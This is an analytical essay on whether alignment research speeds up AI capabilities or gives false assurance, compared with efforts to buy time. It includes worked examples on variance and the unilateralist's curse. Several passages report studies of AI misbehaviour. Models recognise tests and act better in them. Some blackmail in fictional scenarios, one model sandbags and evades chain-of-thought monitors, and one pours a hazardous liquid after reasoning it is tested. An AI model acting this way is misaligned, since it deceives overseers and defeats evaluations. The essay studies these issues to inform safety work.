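In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and used 48 of the tests in their main analysis. They partly confirmed the earlier result. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

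Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and both tendencies were distinct from general capability. Desai and colleagues also found that scores from tests with the same scoring method often agreed more than scores from tests of the same subject. A test's low correlation with capability may therefore partly reflect how researchers score it, so a low correlation isn't enough to identify safety work with little spillover into capabilities.

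Correlations from small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests for AI agents, including one in which a model judges records of other agents' behaviour. The ability to recognise harmless behaviour correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20. This is a reason for caution about the exact figures in *Safetywashing*, though the larger study by Desai and colleagues makes it unlikely that the overall pattern was due to chance.

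More knowledgeable models were also somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in the fictional scenarios that Wang and colleagues used. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports similar preliminary evidence from other tests, where more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more without being attacked. Developers can't rely on greater capability to solve such problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvements in capability would predict. Safety can therefore improve more than capabilities do, at least on the faults these tests measure.

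### Is it enough for safety to gain more?

Defenders of alignment research often accept that it speeds up capabilities somewhat, but argue that this does no harm if it speeds up safety more. Suppose researchers need another 12 years to make AI safe, but dangerous AI is 10 years away. A discovery that shortens both periods by 10% cuts them to 10.8 and 9 years, so dangerous AI still comes first. If it instead shortens the safety work by 20% and the path to dangerous AI by 2%, they take 9.6 and 9.8 years, so the safety work finishes first.

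The result in this example depends on the percentage saved on each side, which supports Guest and colleagues' advice to look for projects that reduce risk a lot relative to how useful they make AI. The reply fails if the safety benefit never arrives. A better understanding of neural networks might help developers this year but help people detect deception only after another decade of research. If dangerous AI arrives before then, the research will have sped up capabilities without making that AI safer.

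A second defence is that alignment research is too small a field to speed up capabilities much. Linch's figures are 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 capabilities workers, or 3,000 and 300,000 person-years of work over a decade. A discovery that saves each side 30 person-years saves alignment 1% of its work and capabilities only 0.01%. If all 300 alignment researchers switched to capabilities, they would enlarge that workforce by 1%. But if they stopped sharing results and this halved their speed, alignment would lose half its progress. On these numbers, keeping all results secret would slow alignment far more than it would slow capabilities.

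The calculation assumes that alignment researchers affect capabilities about as much as other people do. Christiano's guess about himself suggests that a few affect them far more. He guessed 0.3% of the total, about 90 times the 0.003% that one worker in 30,000 contributes. His guess was wild, and fewer people worked on AI in 2017, so the true multiple is probably smaller. Still, a few people can change how much others invest, which a count of working hours leaves out. The defence that the field is small is convincing for an ordinary interpretability paper, but much less so for a method that turns a language model into a popular product.

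Automated research weakens it further, because developers could direct agents like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment to raise a mathematics score instead of a safety score. The number of human safety researchers would then be a poor measure of the spillover.

### Which research spills over least?

Alignment methods probably speed up capabilities most when they make models more helpful, more accurate or easier to train on difficult tasks, as RLHF and much of scalable oversight do. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to pay for this work, so Guest and colleagues warn that a public funder may add little or replace what a company would have spent. Interpretability research varies more, since a tool for detecting deception helps developers improve capabilities less than a discovery about why one design learns faster than another.

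Removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons is among the alignment research least likely to speed up capabilities, because success makes the model less capable in that subject. Tests for dangerous abilities and deliberate demonstrations of misalignment in small models also seem to contribute little to capabilities, since their most important results are reasons not to release a system. Research on resistance to jailbreaks is a less clear case because it has little connection with general capability but can make a product easier to sell, as can anything else that prevents public misbehavior like that of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot.

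Some findings help both safety and capabilities. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some of these only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. Other alignment researchers could then build on a result without every developer having access to it. This would work best for a few sensitive findings, because keeping more secrets would involve more people, any of whom could take a job at an AI company.

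## How alignment research can give false assurance

Alignment research can also do harm without making AI more capable. It may convince people that a dangerous system is safe, or make a system safe enough that developers release it but still too dangerous to be worth the risk. A more pessimistic argument is that safety measures will make an eventual disaster worse.

### A Climb to Armageddon

The philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) suggests that AI safety measures may be like chalk for a climber who is certain to fall. The climber asks for chalk when she is four feet up, where a fall might break a few bones. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, but she would still fall eventually, and from that height the fall could kill her.

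1. An AI system will eventually fail, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure while AI keeps improving, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it happens.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

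It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The authors offer this as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to all safety work, because some of it, such as sterilising surgical instruments, doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments.

The first premise is plausible if AI stays dangerous for a very long time, because even a small yearly chance of failure adds up. But the yearly chance might fall. If it starts at 10% and halves each year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 20%.

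Suppose a failure does 10% more damage for each year it is postponed, and safety work lowers the yearly chance of failure. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure, where 1 is the damage a failure would do today.

| Yearly chance of failure | Danger never ends | Danger ends after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 11 | 1.1 |

If the danger never ends, halving the yearly chance of failure from 20% to 10% makes the expected damage six times as large. If people solve the problem or stop building more powerful AI within ten years, halving the chance lowers the expected damage, because it makes it more likely that no failure happens at all. The harm and the benefit cancel out when the danger lasts about 15 years. So the argument can hold even if failure isn't certain, but only if the danger lasts a long time and the damage a failure would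 do keeps growing.

There may also be a limit to how much damage a failure can do. Cappelen and colleagues accept that, if so, the argument applies only until a failure might kill everyone, though they add that a powerful AI could do worse than that. If the first serious failure would cause extinction anyway, postponing it just gives people more years to live. The argument is therefore weakest for those who expect no smaller disasters before extinction.

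### The replies in the paper

One of the three kinds of reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases the danger, they expect the danger to get ahead at times by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results.

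Others reject the second premise and propose to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The paper does not object to ordinary precautions such as antiviral drugs, but it predicts that efforts to limit damage will meet the same obstacles as efforts to prevent it. It concedes that some measures both prevent and limit damage. A climber with handles fixed to the rock may climb higher, but she can also grab one as she falls. This is a large concession, because much alignment research resembles the handles. For instance, a monitor that detects misbehaviour can prevent some failures and let people stop others early.

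A third group considers later failures as well as the first. Imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack deadlier, but we should obviously still do it. The paper's reply is that we can't be sure the later disasters are unavoidable, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

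One reader of a forum post about Cappelen and colleagues' paper asked whether its argument assumed its conclusion. Another objection was that the argument ignored pausing, which many people worried about AI consider the main safety measure. In the climbing analogy, a pause would keep the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might justify a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware, so if it works, it favours buying time over alignment research.

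Two of the three have since written about how humanity might survive powerful AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count successful alignment as one possibility, though they raise several challenges to it. Someone can think alignment is unlikely to succeed without being certain it will fail, and the case against safety work weakens as the chance of success rises.

### When partial safety encourages risk

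A more modest worry is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety measure has made them feel safer. Guest and colleagues describe a version they call the dangerous valley problem. A company won't release a system likely to cause a disaster, since the disaster would hurt the company too. If research makes the system somewhat safer, releasing it may become worth the risk for the company but still not for everyone else.

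Suppose a company would gain 10 from releasing a system and lose 50 in a catastrophe, while society would gain 20 and lose 1,000. The company will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society benefits only if the chance is below 2%. If research lowers the chance from 30% to 10%, the company releases the system, and the expected effect on society is 20 − 100, or −80. If further research lowers the chance to 1%, the expected effect becomes +10.

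This harm occurs only if the company would have withheld the system at 30%. If it would have released the system anyway, the same research improves the expected effect from −280 to −80. We therefore need to know whether developers withhold systems they consider dangerous.

People may also underestimate the danger, which Guest and colleagues call the false sense of security problem. They give the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to its human judges. Alignment methods can also work on today's systems but fail on more capable ones, so success now can make people complacent about later models. Safetywashing may add to this complacency.

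### Fixing the faults that would have warned us

Visible failures can do good by alarming people. Microsoft could probably have made its Sydney chatbot behave better with existing methods, such as RLHF. Guest and colleagues suggest the world may have been lucky that it didn't. Sydney did little harm and made more people aware of alignment problems. The methods that could have fixed it might not have worked on stronger systems.

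Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, turns this into general advice. Company leaders and governments can easily see some problems, and are unlikely to allow a system's release until those problems are solved. Other problems are obscure, so leaders may release the system without a solution. Solving a visible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an obscure problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

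One commenter doubted that obvious problems stop anyone from going ahead. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders go ahead despite visible faults, fixing those faults can't bring a release forward, so Dai's objection to fixing them fails. But publicising obscure faults would also achieve less.

Dai also considers the reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve an obvious problem before they can solve a harder one. Dai would ask whether solving the obvious problem first is necessary, and whether researchers could work on something more obscure instead.

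The same disagreement came up in a forum exchange about research on debate between AI systems. A critic thought such research might do net harm by making intelligent, careful people slightly too confident. A defender said this sounded like a case against all alignment work, since any unsolved problem might help persuade people to stop AI development. The critic denied making that case, but wanted researchers to give risk compensation much more weight when choosing projects.

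The defender then asked why anyone should expect risk compensation to outweigh the benefit. In most fields, safety work has reduced risk even though the people doing it rarely thought about compensation. The defender doubted, for example, that compensation played much part in the decision to put seat belts in cars. The risk compensation argument is too broad, because it would also condemn most past safety work.

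The critic answered that AI is different because people can build it without understanding it, while those in charge are used to technologies that their makers understand. New generations of AI can do things earlier ones could not, and a single failure might leave no chance to learn from it. The critic also thought the right comparison was with car designers and regulators, who might neglect other precautions once cars had seat belts, rather than with drivers who speed.

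The defender saw this last point as a different argument. Weak safety measures may make people less willing to pay for stronger ones, but that matters only if the stronger ones are achievable, and the defender thought they probably weren't. Neither side had measured how much extra risk developers take after a partial fix. The record of other fields is a good reason not to presume that a partial fix does net harm, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might not allow a second attempt.

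### Obedient systems in the wrong hands

A system that does what its developer intends is dangerous if the developer intends harm. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the system obeys. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Alignment research makes the system more useful to such a government and less likely to turn against it. It could also help a reckless developer who means well but gives the system dangerous instructions.

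Better alignment makes many commercial models harder to misuse, because the developer is the principal and usually wants the model to refuse harmful requests from users. This benefit disappears if a user can download the model and remove its safeguards, because that user then becomes the principal.

The table lists some of the remedies that Guest and colleagues suggest for the four problems they describe. The relative progress problem concerns capability spillover.

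| Problem | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|
| Relative progress | Ask outside experts to check that a project mainly reduces risk |
| False sense of security | Have outsiders audit systems; explain whether a method should work on stronger ones; keep the ability to withdraw a release |
| Dangerous valley | Let regulators block releases; protect models from theft; make developers share very large profits |
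| Bad principal | Keep malicious groups away from large computing clusters; limit open release of the most powerful models; punish misuse |

Most remedies for the last two problems are laws and controls on computing power, which are also ways to buy time. Alignment research is therefore more likely to do good if some of these measures succeed.

### Models that recognise tests

False assurance is most likely if a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, and many models can tell tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to want a task done or to measure the model's performance. The more answers pointed to a test, the higher the record's score.

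They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect recognition would give 100%. The models ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

This measures what models can do when asked directly, not whether they consider it unprompted or change their behaviour. The scores also depend on the choice of records. Every model Li and colleagues checked was more likely to classify a real conversation as real if one of Anthropic's Claude models had written the answers.

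*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims covertly. Covert behaviour became less common, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about that situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

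Vishwarupe and colleagues use invented numbers to show how a good test result could mislead. A model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer concludes that the rate in real use is below 10%. If test conditions reduce scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Repeating the test thousands of times would only make the 5% estimate more precise. To find the gap, testers have to give the model the same tasks in settings that look like tests and in settings that look like ordinary use.

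Alignment tests would probably become less reliable even if nobody trained models against scheming. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more often about matters such as how someone would grade or supervise a task as they went through training meant to improve capabilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

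It is not always clear how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39% of the others. But suspicion may not explain the difference, because the model may have been more suspicious of some tasks than others, and the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that perhaps it ought to refuse, but then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

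### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. Astra had more control than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote there, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

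Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so it shows what the model can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text. It also reported that Astra was better at staying within its authorised limits, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

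Given both results, half as many flags could mean that Astra misbehaves half as much, or that it misbehaves as much as before and the monitors catch half as much of it. Astra's good results in other alignment tests favour the first explanation, but models can also recognise tests and may behave better in them.

Astra's design also worried several safety experts. It uses looped transformers, which run information through the same parts of a network repeatedly and can do more of the work before the model writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), the experts were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the method further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

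### Research that exposes the problem

People know about these weaknesses largely because researchers studied alignment. For instance, Vishwarupe and colleagues report that interpretability researchers at Anthropic found signs of test recognition inside a model in about 26% of problems from a widely used coding test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. They add that models recognise tests considerably more often than they say so. Someone who read only the models' answers would have trusted the tests too much.

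The same research suggests ways to make tests more informative. Testers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse, as in the study of scheming. Li and colleagues want developers to report, alongside each safety test's results, how easily models recognise the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose audits that limit what a developer may conclude from a good score.

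Without alignment research, companies would still have tested their models and released those that passed, with less reason to doubt the results. Critics should therefore weigh the false confidence the research creates against the false confidence it removes. They would have a stronger case against a project that only improves a model's score on a test than against one that checks whether the test measures what it is meant to.

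Finding a weakness in a model doesn't guarantee that its developer will hold the model back. On the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, it disclosed that the model was harder to monitor, and said this showed the need for ways to check alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought. But OpenAI had also cited good alignment results for Astra, and later that month it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its alignment results were bad.

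## Which kind of work has the wider spread of outcomes

Buying time could have a narrower spread of outcomes than alignment research even if it were more likely to do harm and did worse harm when it went wrong.

### The exchange about variance

On 6 November 2022, three commenters argued about the risks of buying time and alignment research under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Larsen and colleagues' post, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022). Max Clarke thought it obvious that buying time might do more harm than good, especially when less able people attempted it. Clarke considered alignment research much less risky, because a failed project at least doesn't discourage AI researchers from cooperating with anyone else.

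Miranda Zhang at first doubted that buying time could be net negative, leaving aside extreme schemes such as trying to shut down AI companies, and so doubted that its outcomes varied more than those of alignment research. After more thought, Zhang conceded that buying time was more likely than alignment research to do net harm, but added that alignment research usually wasn't very helpful.

RobertM wasn't convinced that the outcomes of alignment research varied less than those of buying time, saying that quite a lot of advances in capabilities had come from efforts that began as alignment work. When asked for examples, RobertM named OpenAI, among others. Clarke accepted this and said the graph in the post should then also show more uncertainty about the most able researchers. But anyone who sees OpenAI as the result of a warning that backfired can use the same example to argue that the outcomes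 of buying time vary more.

Clarke and Zhang ended up agreeing about the chance of harm, but that doesn't show which kind of work has the wider spread of outcomes. If research usually has little effect, its variance depends mostly on how much good or harm it does in the rare cases where its effect is large.

### Impact by percentile

Larsen and colleagues drew a graph to illustrate their belief that impact is more heavy-tailed in alignment research than in buying time, with a few people accounting for most of the total. It has one curve for each kind of work, showing how much impact people have at each percentile of ability. They thought many typical participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, could demonstrate a known problem in a real system or organise a good event, but they didn't expect those participants to develop their own research agendas.

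Habryka, who expected that most attempts to buy time would do harm, replied with a different graph. He guessed that some people around the 70th percentile should perhaps work harder on buying time, but the thought of a community of 10,000 all attempting it terrified him.

Clarke suggested reversing the original graph and putting social skill on the horizontal axis instead of technical skill. Most people would then do better in alignment research, and only the most socially competent should buy time. This conclusion depended on the assumption that a bad attempt to buy time can cancel out a good one, while a failed research project leaves other research unharmed. It also depended on the assumption that most people who took the advice would be towards the lower end of competence and care.

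Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, gave a reason to believe the second assumption. Kulveit thought that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for ambitious time-buying work, because a promising strategist would have seen that strategy was important long before late 2022. This test is harsh, and it has little relevance to the more technical tasks, such as turning a philosophical worry into an experiment, which Larsen and colleagues thought needed almost nothing but technical skill.

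None of these curves shows the full variance, because each gives only a typical result at each level of ability. Clarke's original complaint was about the range of results around the curve. The two kinds of variation add up:

total variance = variance between ability levels + average variance within a level

The first term is a gamble only if funders can't tell in advance which researchers are able, because a funder who could identify the best ones would hire them. Even Larsen and colleagues found exceptional researchers extremely hard to pick out early, so much of the difference between good researchers and great ones is still a gamble for funders.

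### More harm but less spread

Here is an invented example in which research does harm less often and less severely than buying time but still varies more. A person who buys time has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good, a 20% chance of doing 5 units of harm and a 60% chance of having no effect. A person who does research has a 1% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 5% chance of doing 1 unit of harm and a 94% chance of having no effect. The expected effects are:

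Buying time: 0.2 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 1

Research: 0.01 × 100 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.95

The variance is the average of the squared outcomes minus the square of the expected effect:

Buying time: 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 25 − 1<sup>2</sup> = 24

Research: 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup> ≈ 99

Buying time is four times as likely as research to do harm, and the harm is five times as bad. But research has about four times the variance, almost all of it from the 1% chance of a breakthrough. Clarke could therefore be right about harm and wrong about variance. It is a separate question whether a wide spread is a problem when it comes mostly from unexpectedly good outcomes.

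The example is very sensitive to rare outcomes. The table shows what happens if we remove the breakthrough or move a little probability from "no effect" to a disaster.

| Invented case | Chance of harm | Expected effect | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying time | 20% | 1 | 24 |
| Research | 5% | 0.95 | 99 |
| Research with no chance of a breakthrough | 5% | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Research with a 1 in 200 chance of −100 | 5.5% | 0.45 | 150 |
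| Buying time with a 1 in 100 chance of −100 | 21% | 0 | 125 |

Experience may not reveal which row is right. If 100 researchers each had the second row's 1% chance of a breakthrough, there would be a 37% probability that none of them made one. Their record would then look like the third row, and research would seem slightly harmful and highly predictable. The two kinds of work would have equal variance if the chance of a breakthrough were about 0.24%, and it would take the careers of many hundreds of researchers to distinguish that from 1%.

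### Is talent or influence more heavy-tailed?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much good individual alignment researchers do, so the evidence comes from substitutes such as citations. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference, half the papers had no more than two citations, while the top 1% had 27% of all citations. A paper at the 99th percentile had 47 citations, more than 23 times the median. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found long tails in AI subfields generally, though less so in research on the web and information retrieval.

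Heavy-tailed fields differ widely in how unequal they are. Daniel and Todd reviewed evidence from many fields in *How much does performance differ between people?* and found that the top 1% accounted for between 4% and more than 80% of the total in fields with heavy tails. Among cooks and mail carriers, whose performance isn't heavy-tailed, the figure was 3 to 3.7%. A commenter on their review pointed out that some distributions mathematicians call heavy-tailed give the top 1% hardly more than 1% of the total.

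Daniel and Todd also warn that high variance and heavy tails are different. Tossing a coin for a million dollars has a large variance but no heavy tail, because there are no outliers. So if research is more heavy-tailed, as Larsen and colleagues claim, that doesn't necessarily mean its results vary more, although the two go together in the invented example.

Citations probably exaggerate differences in the quality of research. Another commenter noted that researchers often cite the same paper even if it is hardly better than the next best one. If nobody had written it, they would have cited the next best one, and the field would have lost little. Pay can exaggerate differences between researchers too. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the best-paid AI researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc. Epoch AI explains that a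 company with enough computing power for only ten large experiments may pay a huge premium for someone who learns something from three of them instead of two, because hiring more people who learn from two wouldn't make up the difference. The article's author knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality.

The commenter Emrik, however, suggested that buying time might sometimes have the heavier tail, because it depends on social influence, and people who already have influence find it easier to gain more. Emrik gave no data, but citations partly measure influence, so the long tails in the citation studies fit this suggestion about as well as they fit Larsen and colleagues' view. Influence also magnifies mistakes, so a few people could account for most of the harm that campaigns do, as well as most of the good.

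Larsen and colleagues allowed for exceptions. They classed inventing good tests of dangerous behaviour as buying time, but thought it might be more heavy-tailed than running interpretability experiments. The data on science make it plausible that alignment research has a heavy tail, but give almost no reason to think its tail is heavier than that of buying time.

### When one person can act for everyone

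Clarke's worry that one bad attempt could spoil the good ones resembles a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several well-meaning people can each take an action that would affect everyone, and each does so if they think it beneficial. The person who most overestimates the action's value is the most likely to take it, so such groups take too many harmful actions even if nobody is selfish or biased.

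In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate of it contains an independent random error. If *V* is negative and each person has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and *V* is one standard deviation below zero. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging *V* to be positive. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

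A campaigner deciding whether to publicise a frightening demonstration could be in this position if colleagues have seen the same demonstration and kept quiet. Clarke wanted the post to tell readers in bold to start with low-risk projects, since careless people would look at the graph and skip the caveats. Emrik replied that anyone seriously considering a big outreach effort could work out the risk for themselves. But that isn't enough, because in the model the group tends to act on the most optimistic estimate, even when each person's estimate is reasonable.

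Alignment researchers face the same problem when they decide what to publish. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the 1970s and published it, although the few governments thought to know it had kept it secret. If ten research groups discover a safety method that also makes AI more capable, and nine keep it private, the tenth can still release it. Clarke was right that a failed experiment leaves other people's research intact, but releasing a method like this can reduce the time everyone has left to make AI safe.

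The model also works in reverse, because one mistaken party can block a good action that needs everyone's agreement. Suppose four companies must all join a pause whose true value is one standard deviation above zero. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one refuses. Real companies may also refuse out of self-interest, which the model leaves out. Ways of buying time that need everyone's agreement are therefore likely to fail often, even when they are good ideas.

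Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people pool their information, vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Someone who can't consult the others can demand a higher estimated value before acting. In a four-person version of the model where the true values of possible actions vary as much as the errors in people's estimates, the best threshold is one standard deviation above zero. If everyone used it, the chance that somebody takes the harmful action above would fall from 50% to about 9%. An equally beneficial action would still go ahead 94% of the time.

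*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support such caution, and cites the original paper, in which Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks often brought about progress most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have kept silent if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. Employees at AI companies may also be too deferential, since their employer pays them, so the model is a better argument for consulting outsiders than for staying silent.

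### Mistakes that last

A harmful action widens the spread of possible outcomes less if people can notice and reverse it. Suppose time-buyers in the invented example could detect and stop a harmful project halfway through, so that it did 2.5 units of harm instead of 5. The expected effect of buying time would rise from 1 to 1.5, and its variance would fall from 24 to 19.

Both kinds of work can produce mistakes that are hard to reverse. Nobody can withdraw a published training method, and persuading a billionaire that AI is dangerous can lead to a new AI company that outlives the campaign. Other mistakes are easier to repair. Relations between AI researchers and campaigners recovered from the 2023 call for a pause, and a legislature can amend a badly written law. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even when mistakes are reversible, people may waste resources undoing one another's work.

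RobertM thought it was probably harder to tell whether an attempt to buy time was helping than whether research was. The dispute over what caused the slowdowns of 2026 supports this view. But Larsen and colleagues said that alignment researchers get poor feedback too. A researcher can measure within hours whether a model has become less deceptive on a benchmark, but may not learn for years whether the method works on a system that is trying to avoid detection.

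Good feedback also helps people to choose projects. A reader of *How much does performance differ between people* described a Canadian programme that rated inventions for their inventors. Of the top-rated inventions, 55% succeeded commercially, and none of the lowest-rated did. The raters could learn from sales which inventions had succeeded. People who assess alignment research or campaigns for AI laws have no comparable measure of success, so they have less chance to get better at avoiding bad projects.

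Alignment researchers also don't often check one another's results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it examined. A pilot study is weak evidence about the whole field, but if the pattern holds, a mistaken safety result could mislead people for a long time.

### Shared errors

So far the comparison has been between one time-buyer and one researcher. The spread for a whole field also depends on whether its members tend to succeed and fail together. If *N* people each have variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, and any two people's results have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their combined effect is:

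*Nσ*<sup>2</sup>[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

The table applies this to 100 time-buyers and 100 researchers, using the chances from the invented example. Its standard deviations are in the same units as the expected totals, which are 100 for buying time and 95 for research.

| Correlation between people's results | 100 time-buyers | 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 100 |
| 3% | 98 | 198 |
| 10% | 162 | 329 |

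If results are as correlated among researchers as among time-buyers, research always has the wider spread of outcomes. But if researchers' results are independent, a correlation of just over 3% among time-buyers is enough to give time-buying the wider spread. The calculation assumes that individual effects add up, which is too simple because two researchers who find the same solution achieve no more than one would.

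People trying to buy time are likely to succeed or fail together, because they approach the same few companies and governments, and outsiders may judge them all by the most embarrassing member. A change of president can also help or ruin many campaigns at once. The results of private work inside different companies should be less correlated, because one tester's mistake needn't affect what another company thinks of its own tester.

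Researchers share errors as well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions, which matters because developers may rely on several techniques in case one fails. If three techniques each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together in one case in 1,000. If they always fail in the same cases, all three fail together in one case in ten, and the second and third add no protection. The paper calls its analysis exploratory and recommends directing future effort towards techniques whose failures correlate little with those of the leading ones.

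AI companies' choice of research topics may make shared errors more likely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that the companies' safety papers were heavily concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. If models behave better when they detect a test, the results of many of those papers could be too optimistic for the same reason. It is therefore hard to say whether time-buyers' results are more correlated than researchers'.

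### Differences within each kind of work

An average for either category can hide large differences within it. In the invented example, buying time has a variance of 24. Half of the time-buyers could be doing quiet evaluations with a variance of 1 and the other half running public campaigns with a variance of 47, if both had the same expected effect. The difference in variance between an evaluation and a campaign would then be 46, twice the difference between an evaluation and the time-buying average.

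| Work | A plausible serious mistake | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private evaluation for one company | Passing a dangerous model | Usually, if they retest before anyone can download it |
| Talks with AI researchers | Making them hostile to later requests | Often, with time |
| Public campaign | Inspiring someone to start a rival company | Rarely |
| Interpretability experiment | Revealing how to design a more capable model | Rarely, after publication |
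| Method that removes dangerous knowledge | Leaving some of the knowledge in place | Usually, if they find it before release |
| New way to train more useful models | Bringing dangerous AI closer | Rarely, after publication |

Zhang made a similar distinction later in the exchange with Clarke. Zhang agreed that public outreach could be net negative, but thought the average person entering the field could find less risky ways to buy time that were also more useful than alignment research. Clarke found it surprisingly difficult to focus on ideas that would help alignment without also helping capabilities. A cautious person might therefore reasonably prefer testing models for one company to publishing a new training method, even though the first is buying time and the second is alignment research. The same person might prefer almost any laboratory work to leading a national campaign.

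## Expected value and attitudes to risk

A wide spread of outcomes is a reason against a piece of work only for someone who would accept less expected benefit for a more predictable result. Comparing buying time and technical alignment research on one scale, including the main ways each can backfire, helps show how much benefit is at stake.

### Both kinds of work in one expression

A field that does *r* researcher-years of work each year completes *W* = *rT* before dangerous AI arrives in *T* years. Suppose one more average researcher joins and works until the end, but her results bring dangerous AI forward by *s* years. She adds *T* researcher-years and costs everyone else *rs*, so the total changes by about:

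*T* − *rs*

Suppose someone else tries to delay dangerous AI by *d* years. With probability *q* the attempt rebounds and brings dangerous AI forward by *b* years, perhaps because it inspires a new company. Otherwise, a share *k* of the delay survives after developers catch up. The expected change is:

*r*[(1 − *q*)*kd* − *qb*]

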